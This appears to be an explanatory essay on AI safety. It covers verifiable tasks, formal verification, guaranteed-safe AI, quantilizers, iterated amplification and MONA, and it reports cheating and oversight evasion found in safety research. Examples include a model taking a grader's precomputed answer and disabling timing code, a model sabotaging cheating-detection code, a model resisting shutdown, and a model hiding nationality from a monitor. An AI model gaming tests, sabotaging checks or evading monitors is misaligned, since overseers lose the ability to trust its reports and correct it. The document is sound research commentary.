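On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which transform the vectors of a space without stretching any vector by more than a fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has a vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is an invariant subspace.

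Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace has to be closed, meaning that it includes the limits of its sequences, and it can't be just zero or the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

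According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on 5 November an internal Claude model working on the invariant subspace problem read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier question. It had a proof by 14 November. The operator in the proof is the limit of a sequence of simpler operators, built from ever larger finite blocks linked by small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

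Human experts had made serious mistakes on the same problem. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Within days, someone found a gap in it that Cowen and Gallardo couldn't close, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general kind of space, posted another claimed proof of the same result. Other mathematicians never validated it, and Claude's counterexample contradicts it.

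Machine checking makes an undetected gap in the new proof very unlikely, but it doesn't check that the formal statement matches the paper's. Anthropic lists some differences, such as the Lean version obtaining the operator as a weaker kind of limit. These differences concern how the proof builds the operator, so it matters more whether the final theorem is the right one.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three independent checkers, which all accepted it. They also expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the more general spaces for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

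They also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement. This makes the theorem false, because applying an operator repeatedly to one starting vector and adding up multiples of the results always gives an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. Lean correctly rejected the altered version. Tests like this are worth running on any verifier, since accepting a proof means little unless the verifier also rejects wrong ones.

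A mild agent might never have found the construction. But people can trust this theorem without knowing how far the model departed from its base distribution, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how strongly the model optimized.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

People can sometimes turn a claim about software into a theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

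Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. They restated each test as a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. A single proof covers every input under 64 MB, whereas testing them all would be impossible because the number of possible inputs has about 154 million digits.

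OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. That is too much for anyone to read, but a sound checker makes reading it unnecessary. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs during the work, so some of the guarantees apply only to the patched code.

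The guarantees have other limits:

- They cover 239 specified entry points, so a program that uses a library in another way gets no assurance.
- They assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program with a single thread.
- They don't cover hardware faults or libraries that a program loads while it is running.
- They mostly rule out crashes, so a program can satisfy them and still give wrong answers.

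The last limit matters most for an optimizer. A login program that accepts every password but never crashes would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, but rarely in a way that automated tools detect. If the theorem were the only limit on an agent writing a login program, a hard search could return this one, perhaps because it is the easiest to prove crash-free.

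Other projects have gone beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Google DeepMind went beyond crashes in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), proving security properties of the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

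The Signal project also shows how to divide the work. Under human guidance, an agent wrote the specification, a formal statement of what the code should do. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and Lean checked each proof against the approved specification. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People therefore have to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof, and the agents can optimize without limit when they search for proofs.

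### Wrong specifications and exploited tests

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the risk shifts to the specification. They discuss a run in which a Claude model formalized a software kit and produced 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the fixes valuable, but a model that writes its own specification and then proves that the code meets it hasn't shown that the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

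AI can often write good specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, judged Claude's specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. For 81.3% of the problems, the benchmark's own check accepted them too. The 17.5-point gap means that human judgments and automated checks often differ on whether a specification is right.

A wrong specification can make a hard problem easy. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was easier than the one Erdős and three co-authors had posed in 1996. The proof was valid, but the problem had been misstated. An agent that is rewarded for finished proofs and also chooses the statements has a reason to prefer statements with errors that make them easier to prove. Specifications should therefore come from people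 or from a mild agent.

Test suites are easier to exploit, and capable models often exploit them. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR described how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program, instead found and returned the answer that the grader had already computed, and disabled code that the timer needed for an accurate measurement. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured such cheating by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model that followed the instructions should fail every time. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. When the researchers hid the tests from the models, cheating almost disappeared.

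### When cheating spreads

Models that learn to cheat on checkable tasks can also start to behave badly elsewhere, so exploited tests are a more serious problem than if they only led to some bad code.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on real programming tasks with known loopholes, taken from the company's own training. They first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending the program with the signal for success before any test could fail. During reinforcement learning the model learned to use these methods, and its scores on unrelated tests of misconduct got worse at the same time. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

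Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in its training prompts that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The spread from cheating to other misconduct apparently depended on whether the model learned to see cheating as forbidden.

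Earlier that year, Mia Taylor and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating, such as filling an answer with words that a grader looks for. The model then gave harmful advice and resisted being shut down in conversations unrelated to grading.

Both experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn, so they don't show how much it spreads in ordinary training. They do show that when a verifier wrongly accepts outputs, the harm can extend beyond those outputs. Sampling from the base model and keeping only what passes avoids this particular risk, because it leaves the model unchanged. Training the model to pass the verifier finds rarer answers, but it may also change what the model does on tasks that nobody checks.

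### What a verifier doesn't see

Even a perfect verifier checks only the output. A proof checker will accept a valid proof from an agent that stole computing time to find it. The cap on a mild agent's improbable actions would apply to the theft as well as to the proof. An agent that searches without limit has no such cap, so the developer has to confine it by other means, such as cutting off its internet access.

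The output can also contain things that the verifier doesn't check. A program may meet its specification and still leak data through a channel the specification doesn't cover. A proof may include comments meant to influence its readers. Arbital describes an extreme precaution in which a sealed AI sends its proofs to a simple checker that reports only whether the theorem is proved, and people never read the proof. This leaves very little room for manipulation, but nobody has identified a theorem where just knowing that it is true would make the world safe.

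Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't show why the agent produced it. An agent that wants to prove theorems can submit the same proof as one that is waiting for a chance to do something else. This matters a great deal if the developer comes to trust the model because its proofs were correct and then uses it for unchecked work, but less if the model works only on sealed, checkable problems.

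### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend verification from programs to actions in the physical world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave a family of such proposals the name "guaranteed safe AI". Each of them has three parts:

1. A world model describes, in mathematical terms, how the AI's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
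3. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In one version, a gatekeeper lets an action through only if it comes with such a proof. Otherwise, a simpler and safer controller takes over. The AI that proposes actions can then, in principle, optimize without limit, because the gatekeeper blocks any action that hasn't been shown to be safe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme in 2024 to develop the idea.

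The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose the proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The real risk could then be about 1%, and a better proof wouldn't lower it. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring actions will also tend to find actions whose effects the world model gets wrong, much as it finds the errors in a proxy reward.

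Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough to get strong guarantees about it. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than biology can offer.

Anthropic's verification project is a small example of how hard modelling is. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Testers then compared it with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the disagreements were known edge cases. This is an excellent result, but it still leaves about 850 mismatches, even though Python was designed by people and, unlike an economy, can be tested millions of times.

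Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to cover everything. A controller for a power grid needs a good model of voltages and loads, not of human psychology. The gatekeeper can use several world models and require an action to be safe in all of them, though this doesn't protect against errors that all the models share. It can also watch for events the world model didn't predict and switch to the safer controller when one occurs. That helps if there is still time to recover, so it suits a gradual overload better than a newly released virus.

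The software results of 2026 have weakened one old objection to guaranteed safe AI, that people could never produce enough proofs. The objection about world models is as strong as before, so the approach looks most promising for engineered systems and least promising where the dangers involve biology or people.

### Sorting tasks by how far people can check them

| Task | Best available check | What remains unchecked | Suitable optimization |
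|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one | Unlimited search for the proof |
| Writing code for a full specification | Proof checker | The specification, hardware and surrounding software | Unlimited search, after people approve the specification |
| Translating or speeding up a program | Tests against the old version | Inputs and behaviour that no test covers | Strong, with hidden tests |
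| Controlling a power grid | Simulator or verified world model | Unmodelled faults and attacks | Moderate, with a safe fallback |
| Designing a drug | Laboratory tests and clinical trials | Rare and long-term effects | Moderate, with independent stages of testing |
| Alignment research | Experiments and expert review | Whether results hold for more capable systems | Mild, except for parts with proofs |
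| National policy or military strategy | Expert judgement, then events | Most of the consequences | Mild, or plain imitation |

The order depends partly on what happens when a check fails. A bad proof wastes some time, and a bad drug candidate should fail in a trial before it reaches many people. A flawed policy may do harm before anyone can judge it.

Drug development also shows how imperfect checks can work together. A cheap laboratory test removes most of the useless compounds, animal tests remove some of the toxic ones, and trials measure the effects on people. These stages test different things, so they share fewer errors than three runs of the same test would. But they are slow, which limits how many candidates a search can try. If a trial can handle only ten drugs, the agent has to choose those ten well before it has trial results for any of them.

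A developer can often move part of a task up the table by making its results easier to check. Claude turned the fuzz tests for the 123 libraries, which covered only the inputs that somebody tried, into theorems. An alignment researcher might similarly separate a mathematical claim about a training method from the judgement that the claim applies to real models. An agent can search hard for a proof of the claim, but the judgement needs people or a mild agent. The hardest parts to move are decisions about what to want and predictions about how people will react. For those, the quality of an agent's work depends mostly on its base distribution.

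## Improving the base distribution instead of selecting harder from it

On tasks that people can't check reliably, a developer can keep selection mild and improve the base distribution instead. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer then gains 1.75 standard deviations over the average answer. To gain one more by selecting harder, the developer would have to lower q to about 0.008. That takes about 130 samples per answer instead of 10, and a harmful output could become 130 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 10 times. A base distribution whose average answer is one standard deviation better gives the same improvement with q still at 0.1.

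But the cap of 10 is now relative to the new base distribution, which may be less safe than the old one. If a harmful output is up to M times as likely under the new distribution as it was among the original people, a quantilizer can make it up to M/q times as likely as it was among them. Pessimistic imitation is meant to make the base distribution safer, while the methods below are meant to make it more capable. These methods differ greatly in how large M can become.

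### More copies and more time

The simplest method is to produce more of the same behaviour. If a model works like a competent researcher but ten times as fast, 1,000 copies do 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that copies are easier to coordinate than a human team, because nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting incentives.

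No single action becomes more likely, so M is 1. Rare ideas still turn up more often because there are more attempts. An idea that one researcher in 10,000 would have in a given year has a 63% chance of occurring to at least one copy, although somebody then has to recognize it.

Rare harms accumulate in the same way. If a researcher-year contains 100,000 actions and one action in a billion causes a catastrophe, 10,000 researcher-years also have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that if each run of a model goes wrong with probability p, a developer should expect trouble after about 1/p runs. However, further runs add no risk if the danger is either present in every run or absent from all of them.

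### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

A model that imitates many mediocre chess players can beat all of them if they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave it the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

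The results depended on the sampling temperature τ, a setting that raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above the highest-rated players in its training data, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 95%, counting draws as half. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

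Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it imitates, in a simplified setting where every player contributes equally in every position. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays the average of the players' strategies, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it acts like a majority vote. If the players find the best move 30% of the time and otherwise make one of 14 mistakes, each 5% of the time, the vote picks the best move every time.

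Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Those larger gains probably decided many games.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most players share. That may be why the 1500 model didn't improve, since its training games were less varied than the other two models'. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They also stress that a model's removing errors doesn't show that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

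Voting is safest where harmful behaviour is rare. If the most common action has probability m, always choosing it makes it 1/m times as likely and gives every other action zero probability. An action that one person in a million would take is never chosen, even if a flawed proxy reward would have ranked it first. But if the most common action is a bad habit, voting makes it more frequent. If 30% of engineers skip a safety check and the rest divide evenly among four better procedures, the model skips the check every time.

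### Splitting a task among many assistants

A team can do work that none of its members could do alone. Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a model X to match a team made up of a person, H, and several copies of X. Training repeats four steps:

1. H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, which saves H's time.
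3. The second model and copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give the team's final answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. If everything goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. With five subquestions per question, a tree ten levels deep ends in almost ten million simple questions. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X can improve as long as the team does a little better than a single copy.

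For example, H might compare two designs for a city's transit system by asking separately about cost, usefulness and risks. Combining the answers requires value judgements, which X is supposed to learn from H along with the facts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced H, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems usefully.

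### Recent tests of splitting

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem can be split recursively into subproblems, and that this can exponentially reduce how much text a model must handle at once. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find a good split for a given problem.

Once somebody has supplied the split, models can follow it with great reliability. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model made one move, and they kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right one with probability

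1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 99.9% and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the whole solution succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would succeed about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts.

The formula assumes independent errors. In the experiment, two votes on the same move were wrong together more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted. Their prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, so they tested only how well the model carried out a plan it was given.

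When models do the splitting themselves, the results are mixed. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let GPT-5 call itself on pieces of long texts. Its median improvement over a method that compresses the text was 26% across four tasks. But in *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents that passed searches to sub-agents did no better than a single agent with direct access to the search tools. On questions about recent GDP figures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 43% when it could delegate and to 35% when it had to.

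The test by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* is closer to the original proposal because it included people. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. On the questions where the model had the least confidence overall, splitting improved accuracy by 10 points on a fact-finding benchmark, 25 on reading long passages and 18 on very hard academic questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the parts covered a conversation's topic instead of whether an AI was deceiving someone.

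The samples include only 191 questions from eight datasets, so the 18-point gain rests on about 15 questions. The failure on deception still matters, because developers hope to use splitting to supervise AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes amplified oversight as reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people can hopefully supervise. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is an open problem which tasks can be split usefully and how to preserve the aim of oversight when splitting them.

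Even if we can trust H, we may not be able to trust the team. The tree described above has about 12 million questions. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous answer that reached the top, the chance that at least one did would be about 1.2%. X also imitates the team imperfectly, and its errors feed into the next round, so the procedure doesn't limit M.

### Asking for the work of abler people

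A model that has learned to predict what people write can also predict the work of exceptional people, or of ordinary people with more time and money. For example, a developer might give it the title page of a report by a leading research team at the end of a five-year project and have it write the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expects this method to stop being safe above a level of ability it calls "max human", which is roughly what any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years. The paper's hope is that this slightly superhuman ability would be enough to help align the next generation of models.

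The main danger is that the model may predict the work of an AI instead. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from great human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. Similarly, a model prompted for a complete solution to the alignment problem dated next year could predict that an AI wrote it, and then produce what a malign AI would write to manipulate its readers. This could be harmful even if the model were no more intelligent than a person.

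The danger grows as the request becomes more ambitious. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden AI that would produce whatever the prompt describes:

| Chance that people would produce the work | Chance that the model attributes it to the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

Feeding one answer into the next request makes this worse. If two successive requests each describe something that people would do one time in 100, together they describe something that people would do one time in 10,000, and the risk rises from 1% to 50%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore argues for many separate, modest requests, and gives a pessimistic assessment of combining this method with iterated amplification.

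A developer can lower the probability that the model assigns to an AI author by training it only on older text, or by describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. Neither precaution rules out an AI author, because the model may still assign some probability to an AI already existing and having faked the evidence. A developer should also never ask for more than the model can do, since this adds risk without improving the answer.

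Asking for better work can itself select strongly. If the outcomes that fit a prompt have a total probability of h, an ideal predictor makes each of them 1/h times as likely as before, which is the same cap as a quantilizer with q = h. A request for one-in-a-million work therefore allows an M of a million before any quantilizer is applied, far more than a request for a competent chemist's work would allow.

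### Selecting outputs and retraining on them

A developer can also collect a model's best outputs, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. Suppose each round keeps the best fraction q and the retrained model imitates them perfectly. After one round, the model's outputs are the top fraction q of the original distribution. The best fraction q of those is the top q² of the original, so k rounds give the same result as a single quantilizer with a setting of qᵏ. For normally distributed rewards and q = 0.1:

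| Rounds | Equivalent single q | Cap on any output's increase | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 times | 4.48 |

If the proxy reward changes between rounds, the final outputs are no longer the top of a single ranking, but the cap is still 1/qᵏ.

In the help desk example, after a second round at q = 0.1 the agent would be certain to close complaints unread, and the true value would fall from 4.50 to −30. Each round departs only mildly from the result of the one before, as does each round of KL-regularized training when the developer resets the reference model between rounds.

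Repeated retraining allows even very strong selection with little compute. Five rounds take about 50 samples per training example, while a single quantilizer with the same final setting would need about 100,000 for every answer. A developer could therefore no longer rely on sampling's compute requirements to keep optimization mild.

The selection matters more than the retraining. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained series of models, each on text from its predecessor, to see whether traits such as flattery grew stronger. Traits rarely grew with ordinary imitation, and when they did, the text usually became less coherent. But they grew reliably when direct preference optimization repeatedly taught a model to prefer its own outputs. The growth stopped when each round started from the original model. Restarting is a sensible precaution,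 but it wouldn't help with a perfect imitator, which would learn the selected distribution from any starting point.

Some versions improve each answer by revising it instead of selecting among several. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that, under ideal training on revised answers, a model's first attempt after n rounds of training is as good as the original model's answer after n revisions. These gains have a limit. If each revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, accuracy levels off at 80%.

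The company Deep Cogito uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for a related method. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses more computation to produce better solutions and then learns to reproduce the improved reasoning. In this description, extra computation replaces H, so trust in a person's judgement is no longer a reason to trust the resulting model. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the company's largest model matched or exceeded the latest models from DeepSeek.

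### Approving each step in advance

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts what an agent learns to plan for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards reinforce earlier steps, so an agent can learn to set up a trick that brings reward later. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be without seeing what follows. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks promising to the overseer.

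They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming:** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a task and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
- **Loans:** A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decisions from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using it.
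- **Boxes:** In a simple grid world, a camera ended the game once it saw a box fall into a hole. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model later made, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns the expected test answers. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

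A MONA agent can do better than the people it learns from, because an overseer may recognize a good step that they couldn't have thought of themselves. But Farquhar and colleagues expected AlphaGo's move 37 to be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

MONA guarantees that training gives the agent no incentive to influence its later rewards. It doesn't preserve a quantilizer's guarantee, because an action with a base probability of one in a billion can become certain if the overseer approves of it. A developer could add a KL penalty to MONA to limit unusual single steps.

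### Reach and remaining protection

| Method | How far beyond people | Largest M | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies and time | Much faster, but no better per attempt | 1 per action | Rare harms add up |
| Voting | Somewhat better than the individuals | 1/m per step | Shared mistakes become certain |
| Splitting tasks | Possibly far, if the task splits well | No limit | Errors and lost context |
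| Asking for abler people's work | Slightly superhuman | 1/h | The model predicts an AI |
| Selecting and retraining | Possibly far, if the proxy is reliable | 1/qᵏ | Strong optimization in mild-looking rounds |
| Approving steps | As far as overseers can recognize good steps | No limit | Steps that mislead the overseer |

More copies and voting preserve more of the original guarantee than the other methods do, but neither is likely to produce ideas far beyond those of the people they start from. The methods that might go furthest beyond those ideas preserve the least of the guarantee.

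Each method limits how much more likely a harmful output can become, and combining methods multiplies those limits. Suppose a developer asks for work that people would produce one time in 100, retrains for two rounds at q = 0.1 and then uses a 0.1-quantilizer. Every stage looks mild, but a harmful output could become up to 100 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 times as likely as at the start, the same cap as for a single quantilizer with q = 0.00001.

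An output reaches that cap only if every stage favours it, so it matters what each stage relies on. Retraining on a flawed proxy reward favours the same errors in every round, so it is no safer than selecting harder once. Voting relies on the differences between people's mistakes, and MONA relies on an overseer's foresight. Improving the base distribution is most likely to be worth its risks when the improvement comes from a source like these that doesn't share the proxy's errors.
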